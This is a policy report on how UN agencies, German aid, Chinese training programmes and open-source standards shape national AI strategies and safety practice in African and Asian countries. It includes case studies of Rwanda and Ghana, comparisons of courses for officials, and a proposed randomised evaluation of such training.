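5. The team presents a draft report to a wider group at a closing workshop. UNESCO also presents a second tool, the Ethical Impact Assessment, which is for checking individual AI systems, and the team discusses whether to adopt it.
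6. UNESCO publishes the report with a roadmap, drawn up in consultation with the government, of institutions to build or strengthen. The government can ask for a new assessment later.

People invited to a workshop validate the assessment by commenting on it. The plan includes no independent audit of the answers, and UNESCO staff sit on the team whose work UNESCO publishes. This is reasonable for a tool meant to start a national discussion, but it makes a completed assessment weak evidence of how a country's agencies use AI.

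UNESCO's questionnaire opens with a general question about whether the government plans to implement the Recommendation on the Ethics of AI, for example by establishing a national AI ethics commission. Governments that had never considered such a commission may do so when they answer. The remaining questions cover five dimensions: legal, social and cultural, scientific and educational, economic, and technical. Under the legal dimension, UNESCO asks whether the national strategy has a budget, a detailed implementation plan and provisions for monitoring. These are sensible questions for detecting isomorphic mimicry, in which a government copies the form of an institution without its function. UNESCO also asks whether the strategy requires impact assessments before agencies deploy AI in certain domains.

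That last question expresses an AI safety norm in the strict sense, but it is one of many, and others cover mobile phone subscriptions, the gender gap in internet access, high-tech exports and the distance to the nearest data centre. None of the questionnaire's headings is about testing AI models, reporting serious failures or keeping control of advanced systems. A team could answer every question and produce a thorough report on connectivity, education and data protection with very little about what to do when a system goes wrong.

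The findings UNESCO has publicised fit this pattern. In Senegal, the assessment found that farming tools trained on data from urban, French-speaking areas worked badly in rural ones. In Kenya, 17 percent of the rural population had internet connections, compared with 44 percent in towns. Indonesia spent only 0.2 percent of GDP on research. UNESCO chose these examples in response to questions about science and innovation, so it had reason to favour them over findings on risk. The Senegalese case is also a safety finding of a sort, since a tool that fails outside the capital can damage a harvest.

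### Who pays, and when the advice arrives

The European Commission's international partnerships department supports a project to pilot the assessment, along with the Ethical Impact Assessment, in 18 countries. The project also pays for a network of AI ethics experts who can be sent to help. Japan has funded assessments in 24 countries, mainly in Africa and small island states, and the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, an American charity, is funding 15. If no country is counted twice, the three funders account for 57 of the assessments.

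The EU is therefore paying to spread a UN standard that the recipients have already endorsed, which is easier to defend than exporting its own AI Act. The standard and the Act overlap a good deal, since both are based on fundamental rights and promote assessing a system's impact before use. But a government that follows UNESCO's roadmap does not automatically adopt the Act's bans or fines.

UNESCO intends its assessment report to show what a country needs in order to write or improve its AI strategy, but countries often start writing the strategy before the assessment is finished. Tanzania and Uganda are drafting strategies alongside their assessments, according to the *East African Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy Outlook Report* (2026) from CIPIT, a law and technology centre at Strathmore University in Nairobi. Ghana published its strategy while its assessment was still under way. In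 South Africa, UNESCO's assessment, a German-funded "maturity" assessment and a government advisory council's own consultation all took place at about the same time, so it would be hard to tell which of them led to a given sentence in a policy.

Governments are not obliged to follow the roadmap, so any influence has to come through the officials who sat on the team or through a later funder who uses the list of gaps to decide what to support. UNESCO says it will use the results to tailor its own capacity-building, so the organisation that identifies the gaps may also offer to fill them.

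### UNDP starts from what governments are already buying

UNDP, the UN's development agency, runs a separate series called AI Landscape Assessments. It had completed 26 by July 2026, with 10 more under way, according to UNDP's *Reading AI Readiness Backwards* (2026). UNDP chose the countries based on government requests and its own programme priorities, and warns that they are not a representative sample. Like UNESCO, it does not rank the countries.

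UNESCO and UNDP assess readiness for different purposes. UNESCO begins with principles and looks for the laws and institutions needed to apply them. UNDP argues that AI has already entered many governments through procurement, suppliers' platforms and infrastructure choices, often before they had a strategy. It therefore uses readiness assessments to identify which shortages are holding a government back, where the government is becoming dependent on a supplier, and what it must be able to do to steer the technology.

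UNDP's starting point seems more realistic than UNESCO's. For a ministry that signed a cloud contract last year, dependence on the provider is a more urgent problem than the lack of an ethics commission. But diagnosing dependence does not give officials a definition of a safe system. UNESCO's approach at least supplies a standard, which campaigners can cite to governments that have endorsed it.

### FAIR Forward and its playbook

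Germany's FAIR Forward programme is much more closely involved in drafting AI strategies. GIZ runs it for the German development ministry in Ghana, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Rwanda, South Africa and Uganda. Its goals are better access to training data and AI technology, stronger local technical skills, and policy frameworks for responsible AI. In policy work, GIZ supplies advisers, helps run consultations and hires contractors.

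FAIR Forward also supports the Africa-Asia AI Policymaker Network, which grew out of a 2021 training programme for AI policymakers from six countries. About 20 of them launched it in Cape Town in March 2022. *The AI Policy Playbook* (Anthony, Govender and colleagues, 2024) draws the network's lessons from interviews and reviews of each country's process. Six of its seven writers work at FAIR Forward and the other at the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. The playbook is presented as the officials' own experience, which is partly true, but the donor's staff wrote most of it up.

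It advises governments against copying. They should begin with local needs and existing law, consult widely, and think hard before adopting the first rules to emerge from the EU, China or the United States. They should allow about 12 months for drafting and consultation, nine for validation and six for approval. The total of 27 months is a long time in AI, and a minister who wants something to announce before an election may well prefer a consultant who offers a ready-made template.

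The playbook's most promising example for AI safety comes from the Indian state of Telangana. State officials who took part in the training chose to work on public purchasing because their rules for buying software did not deal with problems specific to AI. They worked with Digital Futures Lab, a think tank contracted by GIZ, to draft guidelines covering four stages, from preparation to testing and monitoring after purchase. A dedicated agency would assess the risks before a department bought a system, an ethics committee would review the assessment, and the supplier's product would go through a controlled trial.

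If Telangana applied those guidelines, it would have a reason and a procedure for refusing a bad system, which few national strategies provide. The officials also chose the topic themselves. In early 2025, however, the guidelines were still a promising draft awaiting public consultation and had not yet prevented any purchases.

### Rwanda: from a ministry's request to a national policy

Rwanda is the best-documented case of outside advisers helping to write a national AI policy. Rwanda finalised the policy in October 2022 and UNESCO launched its assessment that December, so the assessment cannot have shaped the policy.

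Rwanda's ICT ministry formally requested an AI policy in early 2020. According to the Internet Governance Forum's *IGF 2020 Pre-Event 27 AI Commons for Humanity*, the ministry and the utilities regulator then engaged The Future Society, a non-profit that advises on AI governance, and GIZ handled implementation. Consultations ran from September 2020 to June 2021, and a draft was ready that July. More than 120 people took part in eight workshops. The drafters also interviewed over 35 Rwandan experts, reviewed other countries' policies, and consulted specialists at the OECD and the World Economic Forum. Ministries reviewed the draft in another round of workshops before Cabinet approved it in April 2023.

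Rwanda's Ministry of ICT and Innovation gives outside organizations only a supporting credit in *The National AI Policy* (2023). It names itself and the regulator as developers, "with support by" FAIR Forward, The Future Society and the Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution Rwanda, a local affiliate of the World Economic Forum. The French Treasury is more direct, stating in a note on the Rwandan market that German aid contributed to writing the strategy.

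Most of Rwanda's AI policy is about using AI. Of its six priority areas, three are "enablers" (skills, computing and data), two are "accelerators" (adoption by government and by business), and only one, ethical guidelines, is a "safeguard". Of the 14 recommendations, one would strengthen regulators, one would put the guidelines into practice with a network of ethics officers across government, and one would give Rwanda a voice in international forums. The other 11 mainly concern talent, infrastructure, data, investment and adoption.

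The guidelines themselves came from the regulator. According to allAfrica, their principles include beneficence, non-maleficence and autonomy. These terms come from medical ethics. An official told the outlet that autonomy means preserving human control by keeping AI from overly controlling or manipulating people. This principle touches on the loss of human oversight, one of the structural risks, although manipulation by an app is a much smaller worry than an advanced system that nobody can shut down.

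In Brussels, The Future Society pressed for strict rules on the most capable general-purpose models. Little of that concern appears in Rwanda's policy, which suggests that the client's brief mattered more than the adviser's own concerns. Rwanda had asked for help to become "a global center for AI research and innovation", and GIZ was paying for development work. The advisers may also have judged frontier models irrelevant to Rwanda in 2021, before ChatGPT existed.

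### Ghana: the same advisers and a different ending

Ghana began later with much the same team. It held a peer-learning workshop with Rwanda in February 2022, the month drafting began, and had a finished strategy by October. The government did not officially launch it for more than three years. A new minister promised in early 2025 to review the draft, and President John Mahama launched a revised version on 24 April 2026.

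| | Rwanda | Ghana |
|---|---|---|
| Outside help credited | GIZ, The Future Society, a World Economic Forum affiliate | GIZ, Britain's foreign ministry, The Future Society, Smart Africa, UNESCO |
| Text first finished | October 2022 | October 2022 |
| Official approval or launch | April 2023 | April 2026 |
| Body to lead the work | Responsible AI Office, then a national agency | Responsible AI Authority |

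Rwanda's and Ghana's AI strategies share wording as well as advisers. The summary of Rwanda's strategy ends by describing a "momentous opportunity" and says the ministry will accelerate adoption by launching a Responsible AI Office, "coordinating key actors and driving action". The summary of the *Republic of Ghana National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2025), from Ghana's Ministry of Communication, Digital Technology and Innovations, ends with the same "momentous opportunity" and the same phrase about key actors, but with an Authority in place of an Office. Ghana's officials did learn directly from Rwanda's, but the shared consultant is the simpler explanation for the identical wording.

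Ghana's new Authority is also modelled on Singapore's National AI Office, Egypt's National AI Council and the British government's Office for AI. Britain had folded the Office for AI into a larger department by early 2024, well before Ghana published its strategy. The strategy's vision statement, under the heading "Ghana 2035", still begins "By 2033", which is left over from the earlier draft.

These leftovers help separate the advisers' text from what Ghana added. One version of the mission statement is about harnessing AI for inclusive growth, while the version in the executive summary is about harnessing "AI and AGI". AGI means artificial general intelligence, or systems that match people across most kinds of intellectual work. The ministry now wants a private Ghanaian AGI lab that competes globally, ten AI start-ups worth over a billion dollars each, and a government chatbot called GhanaChat.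 Rwanda's policy contains no similar goals. Ghana's government, or the local experts who helped it, most likely added them during the review.

Ghana plans to support a lab building AGI, the most powerful form of AI, but the strategy's chapter on risk does not mention AGI. The chapter covers only dangers from the kind of AI already in use: bias, weak privacy, cyberattacks, deepfakes, surveillance, job losses and models trained on foreign data that fail in Ghana. This is a good list of immediate risks, and it closely matches the concerns in UNESCO's Recommendation, with which the ministry says the strategy is "fully aligned". The ministry's key recommendations would also make every agency use GhanaChat, without requiring that it be tested first.

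In UCD's *AI policies in Africa* (2025), the political scientist Thompson Gyedu Kwarkye summarises a comparison of Rwanda and Ghana, calling Rwanda's stance towards global technology powers "defensive" and Ghana's "accommodative". Rwanda ties control of data to national security, which Kwarkye traces to the country's history of identity-based violence, and it chooses partners who let it follow its own policy. Ghana treats foreign partnerships as the starting point for innovation and AI as a way to attract investment.

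The contrast helps explain why similar advice can serve different ends, but it has limits. The "defensive" state let a German agency and a foreign non-profit help write its policy, so its suspicion evidently does not extend to aid. Ghana's position has also become more defensive in its final text, which came out after Kwarkye's comparison. The ministry says one reason for building GhanaChat is to keep confidential information away from foreign AI systems, but it still hopes for 200 billion cedis of foreign and local private investment.

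### African and Southeast Asian texts

National drafters can also borrow from regional strategies. The African Union's Executive Council endorsed a Continental AI Strategy in Accra in July 2024, building on a framework the Union had developed the year before. Egypt, which already had a national strategy, chaired the Union's working group on AI. According to CIPIT's summary, the continental strategy promotes an "Africa-owned, people-centred" approach, with investment in infrastructure, talent and data alongside safeguards. It also calls for an African Charter on Trustworthy AI, according to OECD's *AI governance in Africa*. The strategy does not bind member states, so in practice it gives drafters language to borrow and a reason to act.

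In April 2025, 49 African countries endorsed a declaration in Kigali that created an Africa AI Council under Smart Africa, an alliance of governments that promotes digital development. In March 2026, ministers from the East African Community declared their support for national policies that fit a regional framework. African governments are largely setting their own terms in these efforts.

Yet GIZ also helped to write the regional template. The Kigali declaration aligns itself with Smart Africa's 2021 blueprint on AI, and Ghana's ministry notes that the eight pillars of its strategy overlap with the blueprint's. Ghana's footnotes credit the blueprint to Smart Africa, GIZ and a consulting firm, GFA. GIZ also supported the national drafting and hosted the officials' network. None of this was secret, and African officials took part in every stage. But when an African strategy cites an African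 source, it may still be passing on a framework that a European donor helped to produce.

Southeast Asia had more of its own expertise to draw on. ASEAN published a voluntary Guide on AI Governance and Ethics in February 2024, and its main headings follow Singapore's national framework almost one for one: internal governance, the level of human involvement in decisions, management of operations, and communication with those affected. Reuters reported in October 2023 that EU officials had toured Asia urging governments to adopt binding rules like Europe's, and that Meta, IBM and Google had received ASEAN's draft for comment. The final guide has no banned uses and no penalties, which suited the companies better than the EU. ASEAN's members might have chosen a voluntary guide even without the lobbying, because they are generally reluctant to bind one another.

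ASEAN took up safety in the narrower sense soon afterwards. Its 2025 supplement on generative AI, which again follows a Singaporean framework, covers incident reporting, testing, and research on safety and alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend). That October, under Malaysia's chairmanship, ASEAN leaders agreed to create an AI Safety Network. Singapore, a neighbour with real technical ability, seems to have done more to get these norms into policy documents than GIZ's advisers did in Rwanda, but it was also working three years later, after ChatGPT had changed what governments worried about.

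### What happened after adoption

According to the playbook, none of the countries it discusses had started to implement their AI policies by June 2024, although Rwanda's had been in force for 14 months. The playbook praises Rwanda's policy for including 73 activities with budgets, indicators and named institutions. It also warns that governments often fail to carry out new policies because nobody planned how to fund them.

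Rwanda's ICT ministry has since set up an AI Office, and in June 2026 Cabinet approved a separate National AI Agency that will take over the office's duties, according to iAfrica. KT Press' *Rwanda's AI ambition takes shape as Cabinet approves new agency* (2026) reported that the government had not yet published the agency's structure or timetable. The agency's work will include deployment, industry growth, governance and ethics. An agency that must both promote and restrain AI will find promotion more rewarding unless someone protects the staff responsible for restraint.

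Two months earlier, with more than half of the implementation plan's five years gone, UNDP's *Assessing Rwanda's Potential in Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Innovation* (2026) was still urging the government to put the plan into operation. UNDP also recommended regular audits, transparency standards and risk assessment procedures. On the four-step scale of adoption, Rwanda has clearly reached the second step (an institution) and part of the third (staff and a budget). No case has come to light of a ministry changing or cancelling a system because of the policy, which would be evidence of the fourth.

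Ghana's spending plans prioritise computing power. At the strategy's launch, Mahama announced $250 million for an AI computing centre and $20 million for carrying out the strategy in the short and medium term, according to *Ghana to invest $250m in AI Centre, launch national strategy* (Nutsugah, 2026). Even the larger sum falls far short of what the strategy's computing target would require. The ministry wants national computing capacity of 10²¹ operations per second by 2027, roughly what a million of Nvidia's H100 chips can do. If the whole $250 million went on such chips at $25,000 each, it would buy 10,000, or 1 percent of the target. Goals this far out of reach make a strategy hard to monitor, because officials will miss them whatever they do.

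*State of AI Policy in Africa 2025* (Onunwa and Shehu, 2025) scored 20 African countries on 12 criteria, including funding, law and monitoring. Over half had published or drafted a strategy, but only a few had backed it with a dedicated budget, laws or a monitoring system. Most relied on donors or general technology budgets. Kenya, whose strategy had support from the EU, Germany, Britain and Canada, committed about $1.1 billion up to 2030, mainly for infrastructure, but its AI bill was still a draft. Egypt had indicators with deadlines but no clear budget lines. Ethiopia's commitment was much smaller than Kenya's, but it was included in a budget: the equivalent of $7.7 million for its AI institute in a single federal budget year.

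A content agency published the index, and its scoring is generous. Countries earn points for international engagement and foreign investment, so a government can raise its "maturity" score by hosting a summit. Because the scoring tends to overstate maturity, the finding about weak implementation is more believable.

Enforceable law on AI is rarer still, and it tends to be narrow. Mauritius has had binding rules since 2021, but only for financial advice given by AI. For most other purposes, African governments have to rely on older law. Onunwa and Shehu count 35 countries with data protection acts, and CIPIT points out that these acts, together with constitutional rights to privacy and equality, already apply to AI. A regulator with a data protection act and a few trained inspectors can probably do more about a harmful system this year than a new AI office with no powers. But CIPIT also finds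 that East African regulators lack technical capacity and the means to enforce the law.

A strategy is unlikely to change practice if the people who build and use AI have not heard of it. For *Building Capacity for Artificial Intelligence in Africa* (2025), Aryee, Davies and colleagues surveyed 156 people, many of them students and university staff, in Ghana, Kenya, Namibia, Rwanda and Zambia. When asked whether their country had a national AI policy or strategy, 69 percent were unsure, 17 percent said no and 14 percent said yes.

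The small share of "yes" answers partly reflects where the respondents lived. About 58 percent of the answers came from Ghana, which had a finished strategy that the government had neither launched nor published, so "unsure" was a reasonable answer. Another 16 percent came from Namibia, which had no strategy. Only about 27 percent of the respondents lived in a country with an adopted strategy, and if every "yes" came from them, around half knew about it. The sample is too small and too academic to show much about programmers or civil servants. Still, the respondents were interested enough in AI to answer a survey about it, and many could not say whether their government had a policy.

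## What do training programmes for officials teach, and what do they change?

Training courses are the usual remedy when few government staff know about their government's AI policy. Chinese ministries, UN bodies, development banks and technology companies all offer them to officials in developing countries, and most of the courses spend far more time on using AI than on its risks. The table compares five courses, and its risk column counts lectures and course titles rather than hours.

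| Course | Who attends | Length | Who teaches | Time on risk | Whose examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nanjing, October 2024 | 25 officials from Belt and Road countries | 14 days | The host university's lecturers | None of nine topics | Chinese AI and e-commerce |
| Shanghai, April 2026 | 21 people from 12 countries | 15 days | 18 lecturers from universities, institutes and companies | Two of 17 listed talks | Chinese companies and policy |
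| Hong Kong, April 2026 | Officials, managers and researchers | 3 days | Three lead lecturers | Two of three lead lectures | Chinese security work, Hong Kong technology centres |
| African officials' course, from September 2026 | Serving officials who work on AI | Self-paced | Online, with material from Stanford and Bocconi | Part of one of three announced titles | Not announced, on a platform from Google and Apolitical |
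| UN study tour, Hangzhou | About 20 invited senior officials | 5 days | Includes briefings by ministries or AI bodies | Mostly governance, with no separate item on risk | Chinese government and small firms |

### China's seminars

China's Ministry of Commerce commissioned Nanjing University of Information Science & Technology to run the *Seminar on Artificial Intelligence and Industry Applications for Belt and Road Countries*, for countries in China's overseas infrastructure and investment programme. The seminar opened with lectures on China's culture, achievements and record in reducing poverty. Of the remaining seven lectures, one introduced AI and six covered uses such as weather forecasting, health care and the metaverse. Officials could learn how AI helps doctors diagnose disease, but none of the topics dealt with wrong diagnoses or how a hospital should check a system before buying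 it.

A year earlier, the ministry's own training academy, the Academy for International Business Officials, brought 30 officials to Beijing for a two-week *Seminar on Artificial Intelligence and Its Business Application*. In the outline, AI governance is only one word in a long list that starts with China's national conditions, its reforms and "the path to Chinese modernization".

A Fudan University centre that supported the April 2026 course in Shanghai names 17 of the 18 lecturers (CGAIG, 2026). Eight spoke on applications and industry, including speakers from ByteDance, the phone maker OPPO and the model developer MiniMax. Two spoke under the heading "AI safety and governance". A Peking University professor discussed the "intelligent transformation of public governance", and a manager at Midu Technology discussed information management, which could mean anything from keeping records to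 controlling what people post online. Judging by the titles, neither talk was about testing a model or reporting a failure. A third lecturer discussed how China balances development and security, and a fourth discussed AI standards. Even if all four talks counted as safety, they would make up less than a quarter of the programme.

But Chinese organisers do teach safety when it is the subject of the course. In March 2026 the World Internet Conference (2026), a Beijing-based organisation whose founders include Alibaba and Tencent, advertised a three-day April course in Hong Kong on AI and cybersecurity. Zeng Yi, dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, was to lecture on the international consensus on AI safety. An executive from a security company was to cover the security of drones and AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves). Applicants came from countries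 including Ethiopia, Cambodia, Iraq and Sierra Leone. The general AI seminars offered little of this material, so an official who wanted it had to sign up for a cybersecurity course.

China's foreign ministry runs a separate series of short workshops. Representatives of 37 countries attended the fourth, held at Peking University from 7 to 12 September 2026, according to Global Times' *China to work with all parties to ensure Al delivers sustainable value* (2026). In the opening speech, Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin warned against letting a few countries and companies monopolise AI. He was also taking a position on which risk matters most, and that position suits a government under American chip controls.

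The ministry presented this workshop as the first step towards the 5,000 training places that Xi Jinping had promised in July, according to Legal Daily's *外交部介绍中方举办新一期人工智能能力建设研讨班情况* (2026). Spread over five years, that is 1,000 places a year, or 40 courses the size of Nanjing's. This would be a large increase in AI training but a modest one for China's training system as a whole, since the Commerce Ministry alone trained about 10,500 people a year online across all subjects in 2021 and 2022.

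China had earlier promised to hold ten AI workshops by the end of 2025, and it is hard to judge whether it did. In October 2025 Ahmed Saleh, an official at Egypt's foreign ministry, said there had been three, a pace he called "remarkably fast", according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Workshop on AI capacity building held in Shanghai* (2025). China fell well short if only its foreign ministry's workshops count, but it may have reached ten if seminars run by other ministries count too.

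### What the Commerce Ministry's files contain

*A Global South with Chinese characteristics*, a 2024 study by the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, draws on 1,691 files from China's Commerce Ministry. The files describe 795 courses for foreign officials in 2021 and 2022, with 21,123 participants. Each description gave the course's aims, invited countries, lecturers and an outline of the content. The study sorts the courses into six groups. It labels about 25 percent "clearly authoritarian" because they included lessons on practices such as state control of the media, and another 10 percent "potentially authoritarian". The largest group, at 35 percent, was "others", which covered subjects such as soybeans, tourism and preschools.

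The researcher also looked for political content in courses on apparently neutral subjects, and found it. A seminar on port management had 15 topics, at least two or three of which were about China's reforms, its poverty programmes or its handling of Covid-19. Nanjing's AI seminar is similar, with two such lectures out of nine.

These findings are limited because the researcher had no lecture materials and inferred some of the content from the lecturers' other writing. The files came from one ministry and covered two pandemic years when teaching was online. The "potentially authoritarian" group included training on technology that a state could use for surveillance, so a course on smart cities might be counted there regardless of what the lecturer said. Official outlines can also be incomplete. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found evidence that China may be hiding or playing down parts of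 its training for foreign police.

The Atlantic Council study did not examine whether the courses worked. An official can attend a lecture on Chinese poverty reduction without coming to favour one-party rule. For AI safety, the bigger problem may be that the organisers in Nanjing scheduled two lectures on China's achievements and none on what can go wrong with AI.

### The African officials' course and a UN study tour

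In September 2026 the African Development Bank, UNDP's AI Hub for Sustainable Development, Google and the learning company Apolitical launched free online training for African officials. allAfrica's *African Development Bank Group and Partners Launch Free Ai Training* (2026) names three of the courses. The subtitle of "AI Fundamentals for Public Servants" lists risks alongside opportunities and strategies. Another course covers leadership. The third, "Smarter Procurement with AI", sounds like a course on using AI to buy things, whereas the officials in Telangana who drafted purchasing guidelines had to work out how to buy AI safely.

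The Bank's main interest is productivity. Ousmane Fall, one of its directors, said that AI promised "major productivity gains" if people understood how to apply it. The Bank regards the training as a first step towards carrying out a report that put AI's possible benefit to Africa at up to $1 trillion by 2035. That report also listed trusted governance among its five requirements. Stanford University Online and SDA Bocconi, an Italian business school, developed the courses, which may keep them from promoting Google, but Google, which sells AI to governments, helps to provide the platform and content.

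A UN course can rely just as heavily on one country's experience. The UN's Department of Economic and Social Affairs organised its study tour in Hangzhou with the Chinese government. According to Digital Watch's *UN DESA launches AI governance workshop for Africa and Asia-Pacific officials*, participants were due to review governance structures and regulatory frameworks, visit AI or digital agencies, and study how China uses AI to help small businesses and reduce poverty. The tour covered much more governance than the Nanjing officials' course, but most of what participants would see in operation was Chinese. Germany's five-module course, in which policymakers work on impact assessments and purchasing guidelines, is closer to teaching a safety skill.

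### How a course could pass on a norm

A course can give officials a shared vocabulary, such as the Shanghai lecture's "balancing development and security", which may turn up in their country's next policy. But officials also arrive with a vocabulary of their own. China Daily's *Harnessing AI to narrow world tech gap* (2026) reports that Renan Gaya, who directs AI work at Brazil's public management ministry, was already warning about "new forms of technological dependence" at the opening of the September workshop in Beijing. The following month, People's Daily's *China welcomes more countries to explore pathways for AI capacity-building cooperation* (2026) reports, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that every country had a right to the basic capabilities for independent AI development. If Brazil's next AI policy uses similar language, the workshop may have had nothing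 to do with it. Comparing policy drafts from before and after a course would give more convincing evidence of its influence.

Courses also create professional networks. The World Internet Conference listed "long-term cooperation channels" with other officials among the benefits of its Hong Kong course. Saleh had visited China in May and returned for the October workshop. Repeat visits probably matter. FAIR Forward's *Lessons Learned*, a 2026 review of the German programme, reports that GIZ staff planned to build their network of African and Asian policymakers in two years, but the most useful exchanges came after three to five. Indonesian and Indian officials only began an exchange in the fifth year. A single six-day workshop is unlikely to produce a group of officials who consult each other about a failed AI system.

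Finally, a course can lead to requests for advice or equipment. Most of the Chinese courses in the Atlantic Council's files required participants to write a report before arrival, covering developments in their country, its existing foreign partners on the subject and ideas for working with China. The Atlantic Council treats these reports mainly as a source of intelligence, but they would serve equally well as sales leads. In Shanghai the participants visited the financial technology company Ant Group, and CGAIG says several wanted further cooperation with Chinese institutions. Saleh's stated goal was to deepen cooperation between Egypt and China. Only later contracts could show whether any of this led to a purchase. A ministry that buys a system also gets the supplier's default settings.

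### Evidence of results

Organisers often report attendance and participants' gratitude. CGAIG says that the Shanghai participants gained a deeper awareness of China's AI industry and governance, but mentions no test of what they had learned. A good test score would show only that they had understood the material. For a safety norm, it matters more whether they later act differently at work.

FAIR Forward's staff report that their one-off hackathons, in which teams spend a short time building something from a dataset, rarely led to a product that anyone kept using. This was true even when staff had put a lot of time into the research question and brought senior Indian officials to the closing event. One large African institution that had asked for a short hackathon switched to a year-long challenge. The staff now recommend hackathons mainly for practising on real data.

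Another mistake was teaching ethics too late. In some projects, FAIR Forward helped an institution build an AI system and only afterwards invited it to assess the system for bias and responsible use. By then the team might be unable to fix the problems it found. A farming tool designed around large farms, for example, may fail the smallholders who make up most of its users, and a workshop at the end cannot supply the missing data. The staff found it much more effective to start the assessment before building began. This counts against the common practice of scheduling a session on risk after several days on applications.

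Some difficulties were more mundane. Course providers tended to copy standard international datasets instead of looking for local ones. More women applied when organisers offered flexible hours and childcare. Online courses did better when a local institution supported them. Technical lessons for policymakers went out of date quickly. The policymaker network had started before ChatGPT existed, so staff had to keep rewriting its curriculum, and they now favour general principles and regular contact between peers.

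The review also contains a few results beyond attendance. Makerere University in Uganda added several of the online courses it had developed with FAIR Forward to its computer science degree, so the teaching no longer depends on a separate training project. The Telangana guidelines grew directly out of a training programme, which makes them a better example of policy influence than anything in the Chinese accounts.

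All of this evidence comes from the people who ran the programme, who drew each lesson from a handful of cases, often without naming the country. Their accounts of failure are easier to trust than their accounts of success, since an aid agency has little reason to invent failures. But because they had no comparison group, their accounts cannot show how much a trained official would have achieved without the training.

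### An evaluation that would work

Selection is the main obstacle to measuring a course's effect. Ambitious officials with supportive bosses are more likely to get a place, and they would probably do more about AI than their colleagues even without the course. According to the Atlantic Council, Chinese embassies choose and invite participants for many of the Commerce Ministry's courses, which makes the problem worse.

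When a course has more qualified applicants than places, the organisers can allocate the places by lottery so that researchers can compare those who took the course with those who didn't. Demand is sometimes high enough for this. FAIR Forward, for example, received what its staff call an "overwhelming" number of applications for courses designed for women. The World Internet Conference filled its Hong Kong places on a first-come, first-served basis, and a lottery would have cost hardly any more. Those who lose the draw could take the course a year later, after the comparison is complete. Where an embassy or ministry insists on choosing, it could nominate twice as many people as there are places, and the organisers could draw lots among them.

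A trial might run as follows:

1. Before the course, everyone in both groups reads a supplier's offer for an AI system with hidden faults, such as test results from only one region. They write down what they would ask before signing.
2. The organisers draw lots between agencies rather than individuals, because trained officials will share their notes with colleagues down the corridor.
3. Soon after the course, both groups repeat the exercise with a different offer.
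4. A year later, researchers find out who is still in the same job, and collect contracts, risk assessments and incident reports from each agency. The people scoring the documents do not know which agencies had the training.
5. The researchers compare everyone by the group they were drawn into, including those who never finished the course.

The count of people still in post matters because a ministry gains little from training someone who leaves for a bank six months later. The contracts would also show whether trained agencies bought more from the sponsor's companies, as the theory that courses lead to sales predicts. A year is too short to see most changes in national policy, so researchers should check again in the third or fourth year. FAIR Forward's staff found that several countries took three or four years to write and adopt an AI strategy.

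One course would be too small for a trial. If training raised the share of officials whose agencies test AI systems before buying them from 20 to 35 percent, researchers would need about 135 officials in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference, or 170 if a fifth of them could not be found a year later. That is seven courses the size of Nanjing's, and assigning whole agencies by lot would require more. China's 5,000 places are more than enough.

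The African course has no announced limit on places, so its organisers have no reason to turn anyone away. They could instead open it to some agencies a year before others, in random order. They could also add a module on testing and refusing AI systems for a randomly chosen half of the agencies. Comparing the two halves would show whether safety teaching changes what officials do, separately from the effect of learning about AI in general, and both halves would still receive training.

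## Can shared software, data and safety tests spread safety practice?

Officials who want to test an AI system after a training course still need a test to run. Few ministries employ the specialists needed to write one from scratch, so governments and non-profits have begun to share theirs. A shared test usually consists of questions to put to a model, software that asks them, and rules for marking the answers. A ministry that runs the test as supplied also adopts its makers' decisions about what to measure, which answers pass and what to record.

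### What the digital public goods standard requires

The Digital Public Goods Alliance, a non-profit coalition, decides which products count as digital public goods. The UN's definition requires a product to respect privacy, follow good practice and do no harm by design, as well as be openly licensed and serve development goals. The alliance reviews each product against nine indicators and keeps a public registry of those that pass.

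The alliance began accepting AI systems under new rules in May 2025. Mirón Torres (2025), in *AI systems as digital public goods*, explains that developers have to release the data they used for training and testing, the code, and the model itself, including its weights (the numbers a model learns in training), all on open terms. This rules out most of the well-known "open" models, whose makers publish the weights but keep the training data to themselves. Three clauses bear most directly on safety:

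| Clause | What the developer has to supply | What the clause leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy | Evidence that the product follows privacy law and protects any personal data it collects | Whether the agency that installs it handles data lawfully |
| Documentation | The model's intended uses, uses to avoid, performance figures and known weaknesses; the data's sources, collection, labelling and limits | How well the model has to perform |
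| Do no harm | An account of who could suffer, checks for bias and misuse, safeguards, human oversight and what users are told | Which tests to run and what result is good enough |

Developers therefore have to disclose a lot without having to reach any particular score. A developer could apparently satisfy the documentation clause by reporting that a health chatbot gets one question in ten wrong and listing this as a known weakness.

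Staff of the Digital Public Goods Alliance have described the harm clause in different ways. In 2025 Mirón Torres presented information on bias, risks and mitigation as a minimum requirement. In *Navigating Alignment in AI Systems as DPGs*, Gimpel and Mirón Torres (2026) called the documents on models and data "mandatory" but the AI risk assessment "recommended". They may only have meant that developers can choose the format, but a developer in a hurry could take it as permission to skip the hardest part. The alliance's older *Open AI Guide* suggested links to user terms, a privacy policy or a code of conduct as good evidence of doing no harm, though none of these shows how a model behaves.

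The Digital Public Goods Alliance reviews only a product's core design, not its local use, according to its *Digital Public Goods Standard*. It also doesn't require developers to adapt a system to local languages. A ministry could pick a medical chatbot from the registry that nobody has tested in the language local patients speak.

The rule on open training data is under review. United Nations University's *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026), a report for the Asian Development Bank, proposes describing how open a system is instead of requiring a minimum level of openness, and allowing controlled access to sensitive data. The alliance has kept its minimum requirement for now. Gimpel and Mirón Torres argue that a looser rule would erode the do-no-harm principle, but they concede that the current one excludes some useful systems. For health, controlled access seems the better approach,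 because patient records should not be published but a regulator can still inspect them for gaps and bias.

### Why a test in English is not enough

People speak more than 7,000 languages, but developers train and optimise AI models for only a small fraction of them. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which has 40 members from every region, published its first report in July 2026. The report cited recent studies in which the performance gap between dominant and underrepresented languages was not narrowing.

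The panel gives an alarming example from Tigrinya, which 7 to 9 million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia. Machine translation turned smallpox into syphilis, gonorrhoea into diabetes, and intravenous antibiotics into intravenous insecticides. The panel concluded that AI is not ready for high-stakes use unless someone has adapted, constrained and tested it for the language and culture concerned.

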